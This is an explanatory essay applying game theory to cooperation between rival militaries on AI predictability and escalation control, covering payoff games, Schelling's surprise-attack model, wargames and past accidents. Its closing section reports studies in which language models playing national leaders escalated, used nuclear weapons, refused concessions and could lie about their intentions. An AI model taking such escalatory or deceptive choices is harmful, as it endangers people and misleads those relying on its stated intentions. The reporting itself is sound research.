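# Game-theoretic cooperation between rival militaries on AI predictability and escalation control

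## Military AI, escalation and the games used to study rivals

Military AI means the machine-learning systems that armed forces use in weapons, sensing, cyber operations, planning or command. Rival powers, above all the United States and China, are adopting these systems while preparing for a possible war with each other. A system that behaves unexpectedly could start or widen a fight that neither government wants, so even enemies may benefit if both sides' systems are predictable and they can keep a clash from growing. Researchers can study whether rivals can act on that shared interest using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

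### What armed forces use AI for, and how it fails

Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, helps American commanders find and choose targets. It draws on more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), vision software outlines possible targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and another program proposes a weapon for each target. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials said the system had over 100,000 users in September 2026, double the January figure. They credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran.

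Russia puts AI in the weapons themselves. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that have autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator. Jamming is a large part of the reason for this autonomy. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that onboard software can continue an attack when electronic warfare cuts the link between a drone and its operator. At sea, a US Navy boat spent 192 hours off California in 2026 without a crew or an escort, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026).

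These systems fail in ways their testers did not foresee because of how engineers build them. Programmers write ordinary software as rules, but a learned system gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs match the examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Testers can check only the situations they think of and can stage, and a battlefield presents others, including some that an enemy has designed to fool the system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that nobody can guarantee that such a system will behave exactly as intended, and that fixing one weakness often worsens another. Rare events are even harder to train for. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a program for detecting a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there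 are almost no real ones.

Some failures arise where software interacts with people or other software. In a US naval test in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled, and a second one hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix the problem. Weeks earlier, another boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. A Reuters source blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

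A correct detection can also mislead, because detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven picked out a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The survivor says that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers driving home. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the US military rejected his claim.

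### Predictable to whom?

A military AI system is predictable to its operators to the extent that it reliably does what the force using it expects and intends, and predictable to a rival to the extent that the rival can foresee what it will do. People often conflate the two, but a system can have one kind of predictability without the other.

Suppose a navy posts an autonomous patrol boat in a disputed strait, with instructions to shadow foreign warships but never come closer than 500 metres. If the boat keeps its distance in fog, in heavy traffic and under jamming, it is predictable to its operators. But the captain of a foreign frigate may not know this rule, and could mistake a fast turn towards her ship for the start of an attack. If the navy tells her the rule, the boat becomes predictable to her too and she has less reason to open fire, but she also learns that she can push it out of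 the strait by steering at it.

A navy nearly always wants its own boat to be reliable, but telling others how the boat will behave can help or hurt the navy. Honest disclosure depends on reliability, because a navy that does not know what its boat will do cannot tell anyone else.

### Three ways a conflict can grow

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, treats a conflict as escalating when it intensifies or widens enough to cross a line that at least one participant cares about. These lines are subjective and often unstated.

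Escalation is deliberate when a side chooses to widen the conflict, usually to win or to avoid losing. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy.

Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not realize that it is crossing an adversary's threshold. In late 1950, after driving the North Korean army out of South Korea, United Nations forces pushed on into the North. Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, and Beijing had tried to give warning, but too subtly. China entered the war, which lasted two more years. Historians long assumed that the UN advance towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, provoked Beijing. Later work on Chinese records places the threshold much further south, at the 38th parallel, which shows how hard an adversary's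 thresholds are to identify even decades later.

Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody ordered. On 24 August 1940, a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately escalated in response by raiding Berlin the following night. That raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter a side from escalating deliberately, but they cannot deter accidents, because nobody chooses them. Clearer thresholds reduce inadvertent escalation, while reliable equipment, training and firm rules of engagement reduce accidents. However, *Dangerous Thresholds* warns that measures to deter deliberate escalation may make accidents more likely.

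AI can contribute to accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. If an AI-controlled patrol boat rams a frigate because of a software fault, the escalation is accidental. If the boat does exactly what its operators told it to do, but in waters that the rival regards as closed, the escalation is inadvertent. CSET describes a case that could lead to deliberate escalation, in which a government discovers, when war seems close, that someone has tampered with one of its AI systems. The government may decide to escalate immediately because it is unsure how long its forces will keep working. Making AI predictable to its operators therefore mainly helps prevent accidents, while making it predictable to the rival mainly helps prevent inadvertent escalation. Neither does much to stop a government from escalating deliberately.

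### Four games

Suppose two states can each either make their AI systems predictable or field them fast. Making them predictable means long testing, tight limits on what they may do alone, and some openness about how they will behave. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives an example from aviation of what fielding a system fast can involve. Under schedule pressure, the managers of the V-22 Osprey ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

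Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters. T, for temptation, is what a state gets from fielding fast while the other holds back. R, for reward, is what each gets when both make their systems predictable. P, for punishment, is what each gets when both field fast. S, for sucker's payoff, is what a state gets when it holds back and the other does not. The states' choices depend on how they rank these four, and planners can overlook one of the outcomes before they start ranking. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on a railway contest with Russia near the Persian–Afghan border. The memorandum compared the outcomes in which one side or both built a line, but omitted the one in which neither did.

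In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst. A's payoff comes first in each cell. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the order is T, R, P, S.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B makes systems predictable | B fields them fast |
|---|---|---|
| A makes systems predictable | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fields them fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

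A does better by fielding fast whether B holds back (4 against 3) or fields fast (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to field fast and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Better communication does not help, because each state would break its promise even if it trusted the other completely. For both to hold back, either something must push T below R, such as a penalty for defecting, or the states must expect to meet repeatedly, so that cheating today would lose them cooperation later.

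The assurance game, or Stag Hunt, swaps the top two payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the order becomes R, T, P, S. Jervis takes the story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing.

| Assurance game | B makes systems predictable | B fields them fast |
|---|---|---|
| A makes systems predictable | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
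| A fields them fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The game now has two equilibria, one in which both states field predictable systems and one in which both field fast ones. Neither state wants to exploit the other, but each may still field fast systems out of fear that the other will. Voicing that fear can make matters worse, because a state that sounds suspicious looks like it is about to defect. Cooperation requires a change in expectations rather than payoffs. If the payoffs are treated as amounts and not just rankings, each state must think the other is more likely than not to cooperate.

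In Chicken the order is T, R, S, P. Mutual haste is now the worst result, perhaps because war would be likely if both sides fielded poorly tested weapons.

| Chicken | B makes systems predictable | B fields them fast |
|---|---|---|
| A makes systems predictable | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A fields them fast | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here the two pure-strategy equilibria each have one state fielding fast and the other holding back. Each state would rather be the one that fields fast, so each has a reason to commit itself early and visibly. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If A expects B to hold back with probability *q*, A earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) by making its systems predictable and 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) by fielding fast. These payoffs are equal when *q* is one half. Each state then fields fast half the time, so both do so at the same time in a quarter of cases, even though that is the outcome they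 most want to avoid. Stable cooperation requires T to fall below R. Once it does, holding back is the better choice whatever the other side does.

Deadlock has the order T, P, R, S.

| Deadlock | B makes systems predictable | B fields them fast |
|---|---|---|
| A makes systems predictable | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A fields them fast | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In Deadlock, both militaries field AI quickly and neither regrets it, because each prefers the race to mutual restraint. Even if only state A has these preferences and state B has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, no agreement on mutual restraint would leave A better off. Talks can help only if the payoff from mutual restraint (R) rises above the payoff from mutual racing (P), for instance because both governments come to see accidents as more harmful. Even then, the game only becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side is still tempted to cheat.

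In three of these games, both states fielding AI quickly can be a stable outcome. So an observer who sees two militaries rushing AI into service cannot tell from that alone whether they are trapped, frightened or content.

In terms of these payoffs, Jervis's advice for making cooperation likelier is to raise R and S, lower T and P, and strengthen each side's belief that the other will cooperate. He gives particular weight to S, the payoff to a state that is exploited. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait to see and then respond. In his view, the best arrangement makes being cheated once bearable but a lasting breakdown of cooperation very damaging.

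### The security dilemma

A game table takes the payoffs as given. Jervis is more broadly concerned with where they come from, and much of his answer is the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states rarely have such options. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies, so it threatened them almost regardless of what Britain intended.

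Two conditions make the dilemma worse. One is an offensive advantage, when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Each side then gets more safety from buying offensive weapons, and in a crisis a side that fears attack has a reason to strike first. In the games, T rises and S falls. This can happen even if leaders only believe that the offence has the advantage. In 1914 European leaders thought that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation, and they acted on that belief, although trenches and machine guns soon gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

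The other condition is difficulty in telling offensive arms from defensive ones. If some weapons were good only for defence, a peaceful state could protect itself and show that it was peaceful by buying them, and an aggressor would give itself away by buying something else. Fixed forts come close to being purely defensive, but most weapons do not. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover the battlefield. Jervis calls it "doubly dangerous" when the offence has the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of arms apart, because peaceful states then have to arm and behave like aggressors.

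Military AI seems to do poorly on the second count. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general technology with many uses, and an outsider cannot tell what a system is for from its exterior. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Navy put an explosive warhead on a GARC, a small uncrewed boat commonly used for surveillance, and drove it into the side of a decommissioned ship. A rival that had classified the GARC as a reconnaissance boat would have had to revise that assessment.

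There is less evidence that military AI makes escalation more likely, though two mechanisms are plausible. Scharre argues that if one state automates to react faster, a rival that still relies on human decisions becomes less safe and may automate too, until battles move too fast for the people who are supposed to stop them. In Horowitz's account, AI that helps track submarines and mobile missile launchers could make a nuclear state doubt that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate, and in a crisis that doubt creates pressure to shoot first. He also gives reasons to be less worried: militaries want weapons that work, leaders dislike limiting their own options, and a state confident in its ability to retaliate has little need to take risks with automation.

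A more basic objection is that the security dilemma is not always a problem. Charles Glaser, another theorist of the subject, notes that making a rival less secure can be useful because it may deter aggression. It does harm when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off, and whether that happens depends on the case.

The security dilemma also does not explain part of what is new about military AI. Jervis classed warning systems as purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. An AI warning system could fit that description and still start a war with a false alarm. Even if states settled every dispute over offensive weapons, they could still have the problem of unpredictable machines.

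### Arms control and confidence-building

Arms control is one of two kinds of tool that states have for acting on a shared interest. It limits the weapons they may build or deploy, or how they may use them. Jervis's examples are the Washington naval agreements of the interwar years and the treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. A state that gives up weapons can lose badly if its rival cheats, so arms control usually depends on verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement.

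A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes misunderstanding less likely without restricting weapons, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise. Horowitz traces these measures to the Cold War, when adversaries used them to avoid wars that neither side had chosen. One existing measure for AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of shared norms that sixty countries have endorsed. Horowitz also suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, to give militaries a forum for sharing information about the learning systems they deploy.

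Arms control and confidence-building affect different parts of the games. Arms control with working verification can lower T, the payoff from cheating, by making it likely that a cheater is caught before gaining much. Confidence-building mainly changes what each side expects of the other. That may be enough in an assurance game, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Deadlock, it can prevent particular misunderstandings but not the arms race.

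A state that works hard at confidence-building to prevent accidental clashes shows that it is afraid of them. *Dangerous Thresholds* warns that an adversary may take this fear as reluctance to fight, and so escalate on purpose.

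## Why each side gains when the other's systems are predictable

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The idea that a state can gain from its enemy's reliability is much older than military AI. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war neither wanted. The essay later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). The chapter opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think the burglar thinks so, which gives each a reason to fire first.

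Schelling built a model to test whether such fears reinforce each other. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Neither side has any basic reason to start a war, but each has a known probability of attacking anyway because of a mistake, an irrational leader or an accident. If that probability is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80% for both, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Fear adds nothing to the original risk of a mistake when the probability is below 50%, but makes war certain when it is higher.

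The less reliable side determines whether both sides attack. If B's probability of error is 51%, A will attack in self-defence even if A never makes mistakes, and B, foreseeing this, will attack too. B's errors also hurt A when their probability is below the 50% threshold. When A's own probability of error is 20%, the game is worth 0.9 to A if B never errs, 0.64 if B errs 20% of the time, and about 0.25 just before B reaches 50%.

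The error rate a state can tolerate in its rival depends on how much the state values peace. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, objects that the usual analysis compares striking first with striking second and leaves out what a state expects if no war occurs. In Schelling's model, if a declining state values peace at 0.6 instead of 1, the error rate it can tolerate falls from 50% to about 17%, so the 20% rate that was harmless before now leads to war.

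Schelling found that when each side relies on a fallible warning system, one side's fear of attack increases the other's. A radar crew can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber. For a given budget, a system that misses fewer bombers will raise more false alarms. A side that grows more afraid of attack therefore accepts more false alarms. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side reason to accept more false alarms too. Suppose each side raises its own false-alarm risk by half a percentage point for every one-point increase it sees in the other's. If A's risk initially rises by one point, the total increase settles at 1.33 points for A and 0.67 for B. If each side instead matches the other's increases point for point, both risks keep rising.

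The two sides face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both end up with systems that react more quickly to signs of attack than they would choose together. A state can then benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

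### An interest that enemies share

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin turned this reasoning into a general case for arms control in their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). As quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), they wanted arms control to help avoid a war that neither side wants, reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. Many people already accepted that the superpowers shared some interests. Jervis explains that the less obvious claim was that these interests extended to military policy, where most people expected the conflict to be sharpest. For example, Americans had a stake in how well Soviet radar worked if a Soviet false alarm could lead to the destruction of American cities.

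Neither side needs goodwill for this. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) writes that the common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", and suspects that pretending to trust each other makes that interest harder to see. To serve that interest, the two sides might want fewer weapons, more weapons, or different ones, depending on what makes a hasty attack less tempting.

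History gives some reason to doubt how much the shared interest matters. Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds little evidence that accidents or inadvertent escalation have been the main causes of modern wars. Schelling's generation relied heavily on the example of the First World War, which most historians now attribute to deliberate political choices. Jervis finds it hard to name even one war that both sides would have preferred to call off as soon as it started. He still thinks the theory of inadvertent war has much to recommend it when war would be devastating, because it is hard to see why anyone would start such a war unless they believed it was coming anyway. The historical record is also a limited guide to military AI, because people in past crises usually had time to check their machines' output.

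### From a machine error to a war

Schelling (1960) writes in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A software fault is dangerous only if it leads people to decide to fight, and several things have to go wrong before they do.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) considers two swarms of armed drones that face each other during a crisis. Suppose one swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. Because a real rocket would arrive within seconds, the swarm's owner has allowed it to respond without human approval, and it fires. The rival's commanders don't know about the glint, so they see an unprovoked attack. They expect to lose their own drones if they wait, so they bomb the base that launched the swarm. The government whose base was bombed now has a real attack to respond to.

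This can happen without a malfunction. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington research centre CNAS, gives the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human officer can work out what that means when a foreign patrol does something odd, but an autonomous system will follow its programming even if its commander would have wanted something else.

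Suppose, using invented numbers, that one side's systems have a 20% chance of making a serious error in a given crisis. If they do, there is a 50% chance that the system acts on the error before a person can stop it, then a 50% chance that the rival takes the act as deliberate, and then a 10% chance that the rival's response leads to war before anyone establishes what happened. The chance of war from this source is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%, and halving any of the four numbers halves it. The owner can reduce the chance of an error with better testing, and the chance that the system acts on it by requiring human approval. The other two chances depend on what the rival knows and how long it can safely wait. A state can therefore make war less likely by helping its rival recognise an accident, even if its own systems err as often as before.

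The time available for checking depends on whether a country's forces can survive a surprise attack, as well as on the speed of the machines. Schelling distinguishes forces that are prone to accidents from forces that are prone to accidental war. Keeping nuclear bombers constantly in the air may cause more crashes than keeping them on the ground. But airborne bombers can survive a surprise attack, so their government can wait for better evidence before it responds, and an enemy that knows this can wait too.

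AI could shorten that time if rivals automate to keep pace with each other, as Scharre fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI capabilities the way states count planes or missiles, so two governments may each enter a fight believing that they will probably win. Predictable systems would help with the lack of time, but they would not show either government which side was stronger.

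### How two sound systems can escalate together

Escalation can also begin without an error. Suppose two navies each have 20 autonomous boats near a disputed strait, and each has software that keeps one more boat in the strait than the rival has there. The software would stop adding boats if the rival's number were fixed, but when both navies use this rule, each increase triggers another. If each navy starts with one boat in the strait and the two programs take turns updating, one every ten seconds, they will have ordered out all 40 boats in a little over three minutes, with both programs working as designed. Neither navy would have found the problem in testing unless its tests had included the other's rule.

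Altmann and Sauer describe a similar case from 2011, in which the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million.

The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A trader set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very fast, began passing contracts to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in 14 seconds these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised trading volume without bringing in lasting buyers,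 and the higher volume made the program sell faster. The contracts lost more than 5% of their value in about four and a half minutes, according to the regulators' report, excerpted in Mother Jones (2010).

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, conclude that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They compared that day with the three before it and found that the most active of these traders kept to their usual pattern of trading as prices fell. The sell program also followed its instructions, but those instructions ignored price, which was arguably a design flaw.

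The market recovered because an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, after which prices rallied. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that by October 2010 American stock exchanges also had to suspend any stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above states can impose such a pause on two militaries. Exchanges can also cancel obviously mistaken trades, but the sinking of a ship cannot be undone. Trading programs interact every day, so engineers can learn from small failures, while the autonomous weapons of rival powers might not interact in earnest until a crisis.

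In another respect, the analogy may overstate the danger of military AI. The trading programs were authorized to make every trade in the crash. An autonomous boat may be authorized to fire, but it cannot commit its country to a war. The flash crash is good evidence that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners intended, but it doesn't show how often a skirmish between machines would lead governments to fight.

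### A model of accident risk

A simple model shows when this danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate. A state gives up *c* to make its AI systems dependable, counting the money spent on testing, the delay and any lost military capability. This lowers the chance of an accidental war by *d*, and each side would lose *L* in such a war. As an illustration rather than an estimate, let *L* be 1,000 and *d* be 0.5%, the figure from the chain of errors above.

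Suppose first that the two sides' risks add up. The chance of war is 1% if neither side makes its systems dependable, 0.5% if one does, and zero if both do. (Two independent risks of 0.5% actually combine to slightly less than 1%.) Each side's undependable systems add *dL*, or 5, to each state's expected loss. A state that fixes its own systems therefore loses *c* but lowers its own expected loss from war by 5. It also lowers the expected loss of its rival, which gives nothing in return, by 5. The table shows expected losses, so lower numbers are better.

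| Cost of dependability | Each state's loss if both act | Loss to a state that acts alone | Loss to its rival, which does nothing | Each state's loss if neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| *c* = 8 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| *c* = 12 | 12 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

At a cost of 4, each state does better by acting, whatever the other does. It loses 4 instead of 5 if the other acts, and 9 instead of 10 if the other does not. The same holds whenever *c* is below *dL*, so neither side needs an agreement to act in that case.

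At a cost of 8, each state does better by doing nothing. It loses 5 instead of 8 if the other acts, and 10 instead of 13 if the other does not. But each loses 10 if neither acts and only 8 if both do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises whenever *c* is between *dL* and 2*dL*, here between 5 and 10. Each state ignores the half of the benefit that goes to its rival, so unless something makes both sides act, they skip precautions that would leave both better off.

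If the cost *c* of mutual dependability is 12 for each side and the expected loss it removes, 2*dL*, is 10, both sides prefer to live with the risk. The game is a Deadlock whenever *c* is greater than 2*dL*.

The doubts about accidental war strongly affect this result. If *d* is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, a deal is worth making only when each side gives up less than 1, so giving up 8 is far too much. If a war would also be ten times as destructive, the original result holds again. Two officials who agree about the enemy's character may therefore still disagree about whether to cooperate, because they differ on how easily accidents lead to war.

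Now suppose that one undependable side is enough to cause the full risk of 1%. A state that acts alone pays for dependable systems and gets no safety in return. With *c* at 8, each side loses 8 if both act and 10 if neither does. A state that acts alone loses 18, while its rival still loses 10. Each state now wants to act if the other does, because 8 is better than 10, and wants to do nothing otherwise, because 10 is better than 18. This is an assurance game. (T and P are equal here, unlike in the standard version, but the game has the same two equilibria.)

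As in any assurance game, the obstacle is doubt about whether the rival will act. If a state thinks the rival will act with probability *p*, it expects to lose 8 + 10(1 − *p*) by acting and 10 by doing nothing, so it should act only if *p* is above 80%. Even if the burden of acting fell from 8 to 4, which a state would willingly accept alone if the risks were additive, it would need to be at least 40% confident that its rival will act.

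### Which version fits real systems

How much one side can reduce the danger by fixing its own systems depends partly on how often the systems fail. If serious errors are rare and each could start a war by itself, as when an autonomous boat rams a frigate, the risks from the two sides roughly add up. Their errors would seldom coincide, so a navy that fixed its own boats would remove its own share of the danger. But if one side's systems are so unreliable that they are almost certain to produce a dangerous incident in any crisis, errors by the other side add little. The risk then depends on how the two governments respond, and one unreliable side may be enough to create all of it. Schelling's model of surprise attack has a similar result, since one side above the threshold is enough to make both attack.

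How the systems react to each other also matters. The boats in the strait fit neither version, because either navy could end the spiral alone. If one navy limits itself to five boats, the other will stop at six. Suppose one dependable side is enough to remove the whole risk, and a state again loses 8 by making its systems dependable. It would accept that loss if its rival did nothing, since it would otherwise lose 10. But it would much rather have the rival act and lose nothing itself. The game is close to Chicken, with each navy waiting for the other to install the limit.

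To tell these cases apart, a military would need to know how often both sides' systems fail, how the systems interact, and how much time people have to intervene. Some of this is hard for anyone to learn. Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries cannot test interactions between hostile swarms beforehand or work out every possible result. So each side may have to choose without knowing which game it is in.

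### Dependability that needs no agreement

Some precautions also protect the state that takes them. A swarm that fires at glints of sunlight may also fire at its owner's aircraft, and Altmann and Sauer note that the risk of machines killing their own side at high speed gives militaries a reason to keep people involved in decisions. In the model, *c* is what a state gives up by taking a precaution, minus such benefits to itself. For some measures *c* is below zero, so a state should take them whatever its rival does.

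However, self-interest does not always lead militaries to make their systems safe or reassuring to rivals. CNAS observes that militaries are used to accidents, even in training, and arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind an adversary. A navy has a strong reason to stop its boats from ramming friendly ships, but less reason to make them wait a few extra seconds before firing at an approaching foreign drone. It could lose a boat by waiting, and much of the benefit of avoiding a war would go to the enemy.

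## What wargames, model tests and past accidents show

A machine's error could lead to war in four steps: the machine makes a serious error, nobody stops the resulting act in time, a rival takes the act as deliberate, and the response leads to war. Nobody knows how likely each step is, and no war between great powers has tested them. The closest case may be the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes it as probably the first in which two nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-augmented weapons. Most of the evidence comes from wargames, tests of language models, and accidents with older automated systems.

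### People playing with machines

In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders, and the organisers tell them after each round how their decisions have changed the crisis. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) draws on one game that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much their systems could do on their own. An opponent might believe this signal because a commander who gives a machine more freedom has less chance to back down. Researchers have also tested this idea in surveys about automated nuclear threats. But giving a machine more freedom also removes the person who could stop an error. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A single exploratory game can show that these outcomes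 are possible, but not how often they would happen.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run games on AI and crisis escalation for several years. Keating took part in one in autumn 2025, in which American political staffers and China specialists played vice-chairs of the commission that runs China's armed forces. As foreign warships gathered near Taiwan, a naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The hub had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group switched it on but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later in the game, it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some people aboard, and China and the United States came close to all-out war.

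The malfunction was scripted, so the game doesn't show how often such a system would fail. It is better evidence of how much control people are willing to give up. Keating reports that every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became and despite assurances that the system was reliable. RAND's players seem to have been more willing to change their settings, but the two games differ in too many ways to say why.

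*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes a more controlled experiment on whether knowing about a rival's AI changes what people do. In early 2023 CSIS recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to play Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups and gave them briefings that differed only on Purple's AI. One group learned how capable the AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Purple's moves followed a fixed script that escalated from a crisis to a limited missile strike and then to widespread conventional attacks.

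The groups did not differ significantly on most measures. They chose a similar mix of diplomatic, economic and military steps in the first round, and applied similar pressure overall. Later they wanted to hit similar parts of Purple's military network and saw a similar risk of nuclear escalation. But their military responses differed in the last round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while players without this information chose a stronger conventional attack, partly to make up for not having it.

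This is weak support for the idea that a state is safer when its rival understands its systems. CSIS describes six main comparisons, and only one was significant. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive and all were independent, there would be at least one false positive about 26% of the time. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so their 29 choices were not independent. The informed group knew that Purple's AI was roughly equal to Green's, and that equality may have reassured them more than simply knowing about Purple's AI.

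CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran another tabletop game, on how American uncrewed craft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. Breaking Defense reports that the expert players thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. In the accident model's terms, they believed the cost of these precautions, *c*, was below *dL*, the benefit to a state that acts alone. This was their judgement after playing, and the game measured neither quantity.

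### Language models as heads of state

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text. A researcher can therefore describe a crisis in words, ask a model to act as a national leader and record the actions it selects. Hundreds of these games can be run within hours.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of eight fictional nations, all played by the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. The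 nations tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

That experiment had no human players for comparison, but Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to both language models and national security experts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says that the models were significantly more aggressive than the people, but Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the original wording, that model responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario affect them significantly.

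Payne's own experiment was longer and had higher stakes. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent moved to a lower level of force only 25% of the time.

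Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a move one to three rungs higher, and only the side that made the move learned that the escalation was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other.

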